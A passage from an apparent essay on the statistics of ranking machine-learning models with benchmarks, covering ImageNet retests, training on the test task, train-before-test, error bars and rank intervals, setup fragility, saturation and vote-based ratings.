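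Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise on a newer TREC collection in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*. Their assessors' judgments overlapped with the original ones by only 0.15, yet tau was 0.897, so about 5% of pairs swapped. (They list Voorhees's result as 0.890 rather than 0.938, which would mean that 6% of pairs swapped rather than 3%.) Some systems did substantially worse under the new judgments, so a high tau for the whole list doesn't guarantee the place of any one system.

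All these studies changed only the relevance judgments and kept the same systems, topics and documents, so a strict assessor was strict with every system.

### A new test set for ImageNet

Changing the questions is a harder check. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. For ImageNet, they took new photographs from Flickr, the original source, dating from about the same years as the originals. They gave paid crowd workers instructions close to the original ones for picking out the pictures that showed a given class, and kept 10,000 pictures. They then used both the old and the new pictures to test image classifiers from a decade of research.

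| Model | Original accuracy (%) | New accuracy (%) | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet-A | 82.5 | 72.2 | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 21 | 21 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1 | 65.3 | 30 | 30 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 | 64 |

Despite the drop in accuracy, nearly every model kept its place or moved by a rank or two. The original leader fell to third, but it had been only 0.4 points ahead of the model that overtook it.

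Bad luck in the choice of pictures can't explain the drop, since with 10,000 pictures it would seldom shift a score by more than one point. A more worrying explanation was overfitting. Researchers had tuned their models against the same test pictures for years, and might have made progress on those pictures only. In that case the newest models, which came out of the most tuning, should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues found the opposite. The new ImageNet accuracy followed the old one closely along a straight line:

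new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

A model with 70% on the original test would get about 57.5% on the new one, and a model with 80% would get about 68.6%, so a 10-point lead grew to about 11. On CIFAR-10 the slope was 1.69, so leads grew even more. This growth in leads rules out overfitting that would have made later progress illusory, though the researchers point out that overfitting could still have lowered every model's score on the new test by about the same amount.

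The researchers think the new pictures were simply a little harder, and they tested this using the share of crowd workers who had picked each picture as an example of its class. They drew three test sets from the same pool, all with correct labels. On the set that best matched the original in how often workers had picked its pictures, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original. On pictures that at least 70% of workers had picked, it was 3.2 points lower, and on the most popular pictures it was 2.1 points higher. The choice of pictures therefore moved scores by about 14 points, as much as the whole spread between the convolutional networks (then the standard design for image classifiers) that came after AlexNet. On all three sets, the new scores still had a linear relationship with the old ones.

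A claim that a model recognises 83% of everyday objects would therefore depend on how obvious the pictures are, but the claim that NASNet-A beats AlexNet doesn't. Few leaderboard readers would think to check how obvious the pictures are.

### Why a harder test can leave the order intact

Recht and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of how this could happen. Suppose each picture has a difficulty and each classifier has a skill, s. Across a test set, difficulty follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The chance of a correct answer rises with the classifier's skill and falls with the picture's difficulty, along the same kind of curve. The classifier's expected accuracy is then

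accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

where Φ converts a position on the bell curve into the share of the curve below it. A harder test has a higher μ, which lowers everybody's accuracy. But the model with more skill always comes out ahead, since μ and σ are the same for all of them.

Two models with skills of 1.0 and 1.5 score 76% and 86% on a test with μ = 0 and σ = 1. If μ rises to 0.5, they score 64% and 76%. The scores fall by about 12 and 10 points, but the order stays the same. The better model loses less, as in the ImageNet data, because the curve flattens near the top.

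If Φ⁻¹ turns an accuracy back into a position on the bell curve, the two tests are related by

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = u × Φ⁻¹(original accuracy) + v

where u = √(σ₁² + 1)/√(σ₂² + 1) and v = (μ₁ − μ₂)/√(σ₂² + 1), with 1 for the original test and 2 for the new one. This is a straight line with a positive slope, so it can't reverse any pair. Recht and colleagues found that real accuracies between 21 and 83% fit a line on this scale even better than on the ordinary one.

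They present this as an illustration, not as the true explanation. The formula assumes that one number describes a model's skill and that all models find the same pictures hard. In generalizability theory's terms, it leaves out any interaction between model and test. That was a fair approximation for image classifiers, many of which had similar designs and were trained on the same pictures. If one model had been trained specifically for one kind of test, the formula would need an extra term for that model alone, and the ranking could change.

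The wide spread of scores, from 21 to 83%, also helped keep the ranking stable. The margin of error was about one percentage point, so most pairs of models were too far apart to swap places. If Recht and colleagues had tested only the top five models, the ranking would have looked much less stable.

### From ImageNet to other pictures

The rebuilt test set still had the same classes and source as the original. Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, tested 16 networks on 12 other image datasets. They adapted each network in two ways. In one, they kept what it had learned from ImageNet fixed and used it to describe the new pictures. In the other, they continued training the whole network, which is called fine-tuning. The correlation between accuracy on ImageNet and on the new datasets was 0.99 for fixed networks and 0.96 for fine-tuned ones.

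Those correlations are strong, but they depended on how the networks were trained. Several common training tricks slightly raised ImageNet accuracy but made the fixed networks much worse on other pictures. A developer who used these tricks to climb the ImageNet leaderboard would have ended up with a less useful network. On two small datasets with fine distinctions between classes, training on ImageNet first hardly helped.

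Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, asked whether the field would have reached the same conclusions if it had never used ImageNet. Their dataset matches ImageNet in size, with 1,000 classes of 1,000 pictures each, but they tried to make it as different as possible otherwise. They chose arbitrary classes that do not occur in ImageNet, such as "cleats". Software picked the pictures from a huge collection of web images by comparing their captions with a dictionary definition of the class, and no human checked the labels. The two datasets ended up so different that a classifier could tell which one a picture came from 97% of the time.

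Salaudeen and Hardt then took nine well-known designs, from AlexNet in 2012 to recent ones, and trained each on the new dataset from scratch. They set the same tuning budget for every design in advance, because anyone who knows the expected ranking may keep adjusting a model until it ranks where they expect.

All nine designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Their accuracy ranged from about 40 to 60%, compared with 57 to 85% on ImageNet. The relative gains were also nearly the same. When the researchers divided each design's accuracy by AlexNet's, the results on the two datasets fell along a line with a slope of 1.01 and a correlation of 0.99.

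This is the best evidence that a ranking can hold after a drastic change of test, but it is a ranking of designs, each trained anew on each dataset. It doesn't show that a trained network that ranks first on one dataset will rank first on another without retraining. The nine designs also span a decade of rapid progress, so most of the gaps between them were large. When Salaudeen and Hardt trained the same designs on CIFAR-10, the margins of error of many of the best ones overlapped.

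Other studies found cases where the link weakens. *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023) compared ImageNet with datasets that researchers had not collected from the web, including satellite images and pictures of cassava plants. For four of these datasets, average accuracy on the other real-world datasets predicted the ranking of models better than ImageNet accuracy did. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) rescored models against corrected ImageNet labels. The original and corrected scores rose together among the weaker half of the models but were less closely related among the best. Several models were by then more accurate than the original labels, so some of their answers that had been marked wrong were probably right.

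### Rankings as the product of a benchmark

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls model rankings the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks. The idea is that someone working with different pictures learns little from an accuracy of 85% on ImageNet but can use the finding that one network design beats another. Salaudeen and Hardt therefore argue that a good benchmark should above all rank models robustly, and that it may do so even with noisy labels.

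In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and considers them broken but fixable. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems description of his department's research, treats it as unclear why benchmarks should rank models reliably when researchers reuse them so heavily.

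The conclusion applies to comparing methods to advance research, and Salaudeen and Hardt warn against extending it to whether benchmarks validly measure what a model can do. The best model gets 15 in every hundred images wrong on ImageNet and 40 on ImageNot, and a company that wants software to sort photographs needs to know which error rate to expect.

### Why language models are different

Everyone who competed on ImageNet could train on the same million or so labelled pictures, so a higher score was good evidence of a better method. Developers of language models choose their own training text and often keep it secret, so one model may score higher than another because it was trained on far more material similar to the test.

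One form of this problem is contamination, in which the training data include the test questions themselves. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, describe another form that involves no cheating, which they call training on the test task. For example, a developer who knows that customers will ask questions may add questions and answers to the training text, or may choose between sources of text by checking which of them raises benchmark scores. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) study a case between this and contamination, in which the training data contain reworded test questions.

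Unequal practice can reverse a ranking, as the difficulty formula above shows. Suppose the weaker of the two invented models, with a skill of 1.0, has practised the format of the first test, which adds 0.8 to its skill on that test. It now scores about 90%, ahead of the stronger model's 86%. On the harder test, which has a different format, it scores 64% against the stronger model's 76%, though all of these scores are genuine.

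Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues looked for this effect in 56 base models, meaning models that have learned to predict text but have not yet had the extra training that makes them follow instructions. They used two tests: MMLU, which asks multiple-choice questions about many subjects, and GSM8K, which consists of mathematical word problems. They separated the models into those trained before and after November 2023, around the time when developers' reports began to mention practices of this kind. Then they fitted the equation

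A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

to the results. A is accuracy, C is the computing power used in training, c is the point at which models start to beat guessing, and r is the accuracy of a guess. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the newer models' advantage over older ones with the same computing power. It came to about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

Then they trained every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The older models improved far more than the newer ones. The gap shrank to about half a point on both tests and was no longer statistically significant.

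A further experiment suggests that practice was the cause. Using only older models, the researchers fine-tuned copies of the larger ones on the practice data. The copies gained about 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, similar to the newer models' advantage. When the researchers then gave the original models and the copies the same practice, the copies' advantage disappeared too.

The researchers also argue against contamination as the main explanation. The usual method for ARC and HellaSwag, two other tests, checks which answer the model rates as the most likely continuation of the question, without showing it a list of options. Scored this way, newer and older models differed by about a point at most. When the researchers listed the options and asked for a letter, the newer models led by 11 or 12 points. The questions were the same, so memorised answers can't easily account for the change.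 On MMLU, removing the list of options eliminated nearly all of the newer models' lead. The newer models were apparently better at answering multiple-choice questions but did not have much more knowledge.

Rankings of whole model families changed accordingly. As released, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 looked clearly better than Meta's Llama 2 for the computing power used to train it, while the Pythia models did no better than guessing. After equal practice, none of the three was better than the others.

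Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't want to ban the practice. They compare it to training at altitude for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained that way had an advantage. The organisers let everyone do it, and athletes came to see it as a good way to prepare.

The case is convincing for MMLU, where the format accounts for so much, but less clear for GSM8K. Training on 600,000 mathematics problems teaches a model some mathematics as well as the format of the test, so a model that had already done this was really better at mathematics when it was released. Giving every model the same practice removes both advantages. The comparison also holds computing power constant, so it concerns how efficiently developers used that power, and newer models may still have been better in use.

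### Train-before-test

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, turned the adjustment into a general method and tested whether it makes different benchmarks agree on how models rank. They searched a standard software package of language-model tests for benchmarks with at least 1,000 training examples, since each model would need data to train on, and found 37. They dropped most of those that require models to write out an answer, which are slow to run and too hard for small models, and another six on which fine-tuning gave odd results. The remaining 24 cover language understanding, common sense, question answering, science, mathematics and medicine.

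They tested 61 models from six families, none with more than 14 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns). Each model took all 24 tests twice, first as released and then after fine-tuning. For the second attempt, they fine-tuned a separate copy of the model for each test on that test's training examples, with up to 50,000 examples and five passes through them. They tried three learning speeds and kept whichever version did best on a separate set of questions. This produced 61 × 24 = 1,464 fine-tuned models.

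Each benchmark now had two rankings of the 61 models, one for the models as released and one after practice. The researchers used Kendall's tau to compare the rankings from all 276 pairs of benchmarks. The average tau was 0.52 for the models as released and 0.76 after practice, and agreement rose for 274 of the pairs.

Two benchmarks with a tau of 0.52 rank 24% of model pairs in opposite orders, compared with 12% at a tau of 0.76. Sixty-one models form 1,830 pairs, so the number of pairs on which two typical benchmarks disagree falls from about 440 to about 220.

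For some benchmarks, agreement with the others changed far more than average. NQ-Open, which asks factual questions, had an average tau of 0.23 with the other benchmarks before practice and 0.74 after. Tests of the same subject had often disagreed too. The tau between the two mathematics benchmarks rose from 0.55 to 0.84, so much of their earlier disagreement probably came from unequal preparation rather than from different kinds of mathematical ability.

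Zhang and colleagues checked whether fine-tuning could have produced the agreement by making all the models alike in some superficial way. They measured how well each model predicted ordinary text from 2025, which was too recent for any model to have seen. Among base models, the ranking on this measure before fine-tuning agreed well with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, with an average tau of 0.78. This is good evidence that fine-tuning exposed differences that already existed. The agreement was much weaker for models that had already had instruction training, with a tau of 0.51. The researchers expected this because such training makes models worse at predicting ordinary text.

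They also found that a single common factor explained 70% of the variation in scores for the models as released and 86% after practice. Models trained with more computing power tended to score higher on this factor. For the Qwen models alone, it explained 93% of the variation. These shares are high partly because the models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and nearly any test separates the largest from the smallest. Agreement would probably be lower among models of similar strength, such as the leading ones that buyers usually compare. Excluding six benchmarks may also have raised the shares, since one reason for leaving a benchmark out was that practice failed to help more than a fifth of the models.

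### Practice without a training set

Many recent benchmarks come with no training examples, and the choice of substitute examples can change a model's score. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four sources. Its score on a mathematics test varied by more than 16 points depending on the source.

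Their alternative needs only one question with a known answer. The model first practises on that question, getting a reward for each correct attempt, until it has learned what kind of answer the test requires. It then tries each of the benchmark's own questions 32 times without seeing the answers. The method treats the most common answer to each question as correct and rewards the attempts that match it.

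The correlation between models' results on GSM8K and MathQA rose from 0.58 to 0.91, and two tests that already agreed still did. Changing the single practice question moved scores by less than a point. In a trial with one small model, the whole evaluation took 6.6 times as long as an ordinary one, while fine-tuning on a large training set took 32 times as long.

Models that practise on the test questions might learn peculiarities of those questions, so Wang and Heckel let models practise on half of a mathematics test and scored them on both halves. The results were nearly the same. The opening question was essential on a test of medical diagnosis. Without it, one model learned to answer "appendicitis" 99.93% of the time, because a model's answers always match each other if it gives the same one every time.

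The method also changed some conclusions about reasoning. Several research groups had reported that extra training raised the mathematics scores of Qwen models with 7 billion parameters by about 27 points on average. After Wang and Heckel applied their procedure, the original models nearly caught up. But a model that had learned from the output of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model, kept its lead. The procedure isn't suitable for writing code, because two correct programs may look quite different and a majority vote therefore means little. Wang and Heckel have not yet tried it on agents.

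### Potential and performance on release

Most people use a model as the developer released it, without fine-tuning it. If one model has had more practice at answering questions, it will answer their questions better, so a ranking that removes the benefit of practice leaves out a difference that matters to them. They could instead use the ranking from a benchmark close to their own work.

Zhang and colleagues reply that even benchmarks for the same skill give conflicting rankings when models are tested as released, so it is hard to know which one to trust. No benchmark matches an application exactly, and many organisations adapt models before using them. They don't propose to replace ordinary testing. In their view, ordinary testing measures how ready a model is for immediate use, while train-before-test compares what models could achieve after adaptation, which they call potential.

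The right ranking seems to depend on how the model will be used, and a ranking by potential after fine-tuning can reasonably differ from one by performance on release. A hospital that plans to fine-tune an open model on its own records should care about potential. If it wants to use a model immediately, it should care about performance on release, even though benchmarks agree more after fine-tuning. Neither ranking establishes how capable a model is in absolute terms. A score after fine-tuning depends on the data used, as the 16-point differences in Wang and Heckel's trial show.

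Outsiders can test many commercial models only as released, because the companies don't easily allow fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues blame the companies for this and hope the method will give them a reason to allow it. Until they do, anyone comparing those models has to use scores that mix ability with an unknown amount of practice.

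## How large a gap must be before one model ranks above another

Even if two models have had the same practice, the weaker one can score higher because the test happens to contain questions that suit it. A gap between two scores is therefore evidence of a real difference only if it is larger than luck tends to produce.

Suppose two models take the same 500-item test. The first answers 400 items correctly and the second 390, so the first leads by 80% to 78%. Both models solve 360 of the items and neither solves another 70, so the gap comes entirely from the remaining 70. The first model alone solves 40 of these, and the second alone solves the other 30. If the models were equally good, each of these items would be like a coin toss, and 70 coin tosses split 40 to 30 or more unevenly over a quarter of the time.

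The usual way to express this uncertainty is the standard error, the typical size of the error in an estimate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating it from the difference on each item, d, which is 1 if only the first model solved the item, −1 if only the second did, and 0 otherwise:

standard error = √(Var(d)/n) = √(0.1396/500) = 0.017

The variance of the per-item score difference is 70/500 − 0.02² = 0.1396. The 2-point gap therefore has a standard error of 1.7 points and a 95% confidence interval from about −1.3 to 5.3 points. Because the interval includes zero, the result doesn't establish which model ranks higher.

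By convention, a gap counts as real only if it is at least about two standard errors. For a 2-point gap, this would take 4 × 0.1396/0.02², or about 1,400 items. Even then, the test would have only about an even chance of detecting a true 2-point gap, because the measured gap would be smaller than 2 points in about half of all tests. For an 80% chance, Miller's formula for planning a test replaces the 4 with 7.85, which raises the requirement to about 2,700 items. Detecting a gap half as large would take four times as many items.

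### Why both models should answer the same items

Item difficulty cancels out only if both models answer the same items. If each model answered its own set of 500 items, the variances of the two scores would add, and the standard error of the gap would be 2.6 points. It would then take about 3,300 items per model for a 2-point gap to equal two standard errors.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on most tests, the standard error of a paired gap is about the same as that of a single model's score, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of the n items the model solved. For the invented example, this formula gives 1.8 points, close to the correct 1.7. A reader can therefore roughly check a published gap without seeing the answers to individual items.

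Published scores don't always cover the same items. Epoch AI, a research organisation, notes that OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, because of infrastructure issues. A model that scores 70% on 477 problems could score anywhere from 67% to 71% on all 500.

The formula also assumes that the items are independent. Reading tests often include several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. For DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points after adjusting for this dependence, about three times the 0.44 given by the formula. For a mathematics test that repeats 250 problems in ten languages, the same adjustment nearly doubled the standard error.

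Models may also give different answers when they repeat a test. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that a score from a single run per task could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the run. Averaging several answers to each item reduces this error, but not the error from the choice of items. On HumanEval, a programming test with only 164 tasks, Wang estimates that a gap has to be about 11 points to be significant without pairing, 8 points with pairing, and 2 to 4 points with both pairing and averaging.

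### Reporting a range of ranks

A leaderboard that lists the two invented models as first and second doesn't show that their order is uncertain. An evaluator can instead report the range of ranks each model could hold given the evidence. After testing every pair of models, the evaluator counts how many are clearly better than a given model and how many are clearly worse. The model's best possible rank is one plus the number of clearly better models, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number of clearly worse ones.

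Suppose three more models take the test alongside the original two, B and C, and every gap has a standard error of 1.7 points. The five models form 10 pairs, so there are 10 chances of a false result from luck. A simple correction divides the permitted 5% error among the pairs. This raises the required gap from about 2 standard errors to 2.8, or just under 5 points.

| Model | Score (%) | Clearly better models | Clearly worse models | Range of ranks |
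|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84 | none | C, D, E | 1–2 |
| B | 80 | none | D, E | 1–3 |
| C | 78 | A | E | 2–4 |
| D | 74 | A, B | none | 3–5 |
| E | 70 | A, B, C | none | 4–5 |

No model has a definite rank, but the ranges rule out many orderings. A must be first or second, and E can't be in the top three.

Even a large test can leave some ranks uncertain. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed the published MMLU scores of nine older models. MMLU has 14,042 questions, yet three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant after a correction for comparing all 36 pairs. One was Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.8-point lead over GPT-4o. Only the total scores were public, so Chandrahas couldn't compare the models' answers question by question. A paired test, which uses those comparisons, might have separated some of these models.

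The range of ranks a model could hold also depends on what the ranking is meant to cover. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, analysed 15 models that had answered 100 questions in each of MMLU's 57 subjects, with 100 different prompts. When they treated all 570,000 answers per model as separate observations, every model had a single definite rank. When they instead treated the 57 subjects as a sample of the subjects MMLU might have covered, the same scores gave overlapping ranges, and three models could each have been fourth. In virology, nearly all the models were tied. The narrow ranges apply to this exact set of questions and prompts, so someone who wants to use a model for a new subject needs the wide ones.

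Some of the definite ranks depended on tiny gaps, so the researchers also suggest testing whether a gap exceeds a margin that matters in practice, such as 2 points. Their other paper, Neuhof and Benjamini's *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026), warns that a popular shortcut, the bootstrap, can be unreliable when models are tied. The bootstrap redraws the test data at random many times and records how the ranks change. In their simulations, the resulting ranges contained the true ranks 98% of the time when no models were tied but only 66% of the time when some were.

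Repeatedly checking a leaderboard while results are still coming in also increases the chance of being misled. In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated six equally good models and checked their ranks 200 times during the test. Standard methods with a nominal error rate of 5% made at least one false claim in 30 to 51% of runs. A method they designed for repeated checks did so in 1.6%.

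### Error from the evaluation setup

More items reduce sampling error but not error from the evaluation setup, as the projections for the agent benchmarks showed.

Suppose that rewording the prompt typically shifts the gap between the two invented models by 2 points in either direction. With 500 items, the combined error is √(1.7² + 2²) = 2.6 points. With 50,000 items, the sampling error is only about 0.2 points, but the combined error is still 2.0. The evaluator would know almost exactly how the models compare on this prompt, but would have learned little about how they compare when the prompt is reworded.

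The computing resources available during a test can change a model's score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a 6-percentage-point difference on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the setups with the most and the least resources. The leading models on such tests are often only a few points apart.

### The fragility grid

*There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, August 2026) tested how much the choice of setup can change a ranking. Twelve publicly downloadable models answered the same 3,679 four-option questions from ARC, HellaSwag, MMLU and TruthfulQA under each of 26 setups, which Parupudi calls the fragility grid.

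Twenty-four of the setups combined each of four prompt templates with each of six orders of the answer options, and a program read the model's choice from its reply. The other two scored each option by the probability the model gave it as a continuation of the question, which is the default method in some widely used evaluation software. Parupudi considers all 26 setups defensible and designed none of them to cause mistakes.

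Google's gemma4-31b scored from 31% to 89% depending on the setup. Even the two steadiest models had a range of more than 18 points. Four models each finished first in at least one setup.

| Type of setup | Number of setups | Winner | Lead in questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options labelled with letters, two templates | 12 | gemma4-31b in all 12 | 158–240 |
| Options labelled with digits | 6 | qwen3-14b in all 6 | 91–292 |
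| Instruction to pick the best choice | 6 | gemma4-31b in 4, qwen3-14b in 2 | 7–27 |
| Likelihood of each option | 2 | llama3.3-70b and mixtral-8x7b, once each | 1 and 3 |

By Wang's rule of thumb, a lead on this test has a standard error of roughly 20 to 30 questions. The leads of 1 and 3 questions are therefore negligible, and the leads of 7 to 27 are also too small to establish a winner. But the leads in the first two rows are much larger than chance would explain. With one template, replacing the letters A to D with the digits 1 to 4 changed the winner, whatever the order of the options. When Parupudi left out TruthfulQA, the number of winners fell from four to three.

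The rest of the ranking also changed. Kendall's tau between the main setup and each of the others averaged 0.42, so about 29% of model pairs changed order. Mixtral-8x7b ranked first in one setup and eleventh of twelve in the main one.

Some of this variation probably has little to do with what the models know. Guessing would score 25%, and a model that can score 89% surely knows more than a score of 31% suggests. Parupudi cut off replies after eight tokens (short pieces of text) and marked unreadable ones as wrong, so a model could lose the point by starting with an explanation. Such failures are poor evidence about a model's knowledge, though a buyer whose software needs replies in a fixed format might want to count them.

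Parupudi also argues, less convincingly, that the data don't establish the order of neighbouring models, because these models tie on the questions that both answer consistently. A question counts as consistent only if a model gets it right in all 26 setups or wrong in all 26. Such a question separates two models only if one always gets it right and the other always gets it wrong, but even a model that was guessing would probably get it right at least once in 26 attempts. Only 72 to 336 questions per pair were consistent for both models, and a tie on so few, selected in this way, is weak evidence of how the models compare on the other 3,000 or more.

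The grid comes from one author's study of multiple-choice tests, and its largest model has 70 billion parameters. It doesn't cover the leading commercial models, written answers or agents, so the effect may be larger or smaller for them. But it shows that an honest evaluator can change the winner among these 12 models by choosing a different answer format.

### Why a good test stops working at the frontier

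How reliably a test ranks models also depends on which models take it. Khosravi and Huo analysed a January 2024 leaderboard of 395 language models and measured how much of the final order was certain after the models had answered half the questions. For 20 models spread across the MMLU leaderboard, 91% of the pairwise orderings were certain. For the top 20 models, only 50% were certain on MMLU, and none were on another test, ARC-Challenge.

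Relative reliability falls in the same way. It was 0.80 in the earlier example with 100 tasks and one scaffold, where the models typically differed from the average by 10 points. If only the leading models took that test and they typically differed from their own average by 3 points, relative reliability would be 0.0009/(0.0009 + 0.0025), or 0.26. A developer who quotes a benchmark's reliability should therefore say which models it was calculated for.

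As models improve, their scores approach the maximum, and the benchmark saturates. If a model scores 97%, another model can beat it by at most 3 points, and errors in the answer key may account for some of those points.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, tried to measure how common saturation is. They selected 60 text-based benchmarks, many of them from the reports that large developers publish with new models, and collected the scores of the top five models on each. Their index compares the gap between the first and fifth models with the standard error of that gap:

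R = (s₁ − s₅)/standard error

saturation = exp(−R²)

The index is near 1 when the top five models score too close together to tell apart, and near 0 when their scores are far apart. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, the study's threshold for high saturation, and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9.

The count of 29 depends heavily on how the index calculates the standard error. It uses the square root of the number of items instead of the number itself, so that a few huge benchmarks don't dominate the results. Suppose the best model scores 92% on a test with 10,000 questions and the fifth-best scores 90%. The index treats the test as if it had 100 questions, so the standard error is 4 points and saturation is 0.78, which is high. The ordinary standard error is 0.4 points even without pairing, which puts the two models five standard errors apart.

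When Akhtar and colleagues used the actual number of items, the ranking of benchmarks by saturation changed little, with a correlation of 0.92, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five. Their study is therefore better evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than about how many are saturated.

Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated and larger ones less so, though part of the effect of size is automatic because the formula includes it. Keeping the questions secret made no clear difference, but only four of the benchmarks did so. The researchers also point out that scores can bunch together for different reasons. Top models that all score close to the maximum on a sound test may have mastered the task. If their scores bunch at a low level, which the researchers call stagnation, a better kind of model may spread them out again.

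A benchmark can go from very hard to fairly easy in less than two years. When Phan and colleagues published *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of reasoning across many disciplines, in early 2025, the best model scored 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. That model used tools, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but the rise is large. When the best score was 8%, all models were within 8 points of each other, and if progress continues, the best models will soon be close together near the top of the scale.

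### What a ranking can support

A ranking usually gives better evidence about coarse groups of models than about the order of neighbouring models. Khosravi and Huo sort models into tiers. A model's tier is one plus the length of the longest chain of models above it, each clearly better than the next. Among the five invented models, A and B are in the first tier, and C and D are in the second. E is in the third because A is clearly better than C, and C is clearly better than E. Models in different tiers may still be too close to separate, as B and C are. Halfway through MMLU, the top 20 models on the real leaderboard formed about three tiers, while all 395 formed about 21.

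A benchmark's name can also suggest a broader ranking than the test supports. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks for the same concept often ranked the models quite differently. The accuracy ranking on BBQ, a test of social bias, was closer to the rankings on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests. Someone who chose the top model on BBQ to avoid bias might therefore have selected for reasoning ability instead.

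A ranking should be reported with the kind of questions it covers, the models compared, the date and the setup. For the five invented models, a fair claim would be that A and B did better than D and E on questions of this kind, with this prompt, in the month of the test. To claim that A was the best of the five, an evaluator would need more questions to separate it from B, and other setups to check that its lead didn't depend on the prompt.

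## Scales that claim to show how much better a model is

A buyer who knows that one model ranks above another may still wonder whether the difference is worth paying for. Subtracting the lower score from the higher one looks like the obvious way to find out, but the result depends on the scale. Suppose an old model solves 60% of the tasks in a test, its successor solves 90%, and the newest model solves 99%. In percentage points, the step from 60 to 90 is more than three times as large as the step from 90 to 99. In log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures, it is the smaller of the two:

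ln(90/10) − ln(60/40) = 1.8

ln(99/1) − ln(90/10) = 2.4

Either scale may suit a particular user. One firm gives the model separate small jobs and has a person redo the failures. Moving from a 60% success rate to 90% leaves 30 fewer jobs to redo per hundred, and moving to 99% leaves only 9 fewer still. Another firm's jobs each consist of ten such tasks in a row, and one failure ruins the job. If failures are independent, the same upgrades raise its rate of completed jobs from under 1% to 35% and then to 90%, so the second upgrade is worth more. Both firms would rank the three models in the same order.

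### Is progress speeding up?

Anyone who says AI progress is speeding up is comparing the sizes of gains made at different times. Suppose the best model can handle one-hour tasks in January, two-hour tasks in May, four-hour tasks in September and eight-hour tasks the following January. Progress is accelerating if we measure it in hours, since the gains are 1, 2 and 4, but it is steady if we measure it in doublings. It would be slowing down on a scale that compressed long tasks even more.

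Choosing between these scales is hard because none of them measures capability itself. A score reflects skill at answering certain questions, and that skill is related to whatever people care about. Scores can rank models correctly even if both relationships are loose, but they show how much better one model is only if both are almost as exact as a physical law. For example, someone who types 80 words a minute is exactly twice as fast as someone who types 40, and is probably the better secretary, but nobody would say twice as good. On this argument, a chart of general AI capability has no good y-axis. It can show a particular measurement, whose curve may be straight or steep for reasons unrelated to the models.

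That seems right for "capability" in general, but narrower questions often have their own units, such as the number of failures or the money someone would pay for an upgrade.

Benchmark makers also aim new tests at whatever current models find hard, and since 2024 many new tests have covered mathematics, programming and reasoning, which developers were training for at the same time. A scale built from all the available tests could therefore favour the newest models' strengths and make their progress look faster. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. It didn't see the same acceleration on another test, WeirdML V2, but it had only about a year of data on that test from before reasoning models arrived.

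### Ratings from votes

One way to get a scale with equal steps is to let models compete. On LMArena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that assumes each competitor has a single strength. Elo ratings in chess use the same curve:

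expected win rate of A against B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If model A's rating, R_A, is 100 points higher than model B's, R_B, A's expected win rate is 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)), or 64%, counting a tie as half a win. A lead of 200 points gives 76%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. Every 100 points multiplies the odds of winning by 1.78, whether the models are near the top of the list or the bottom.

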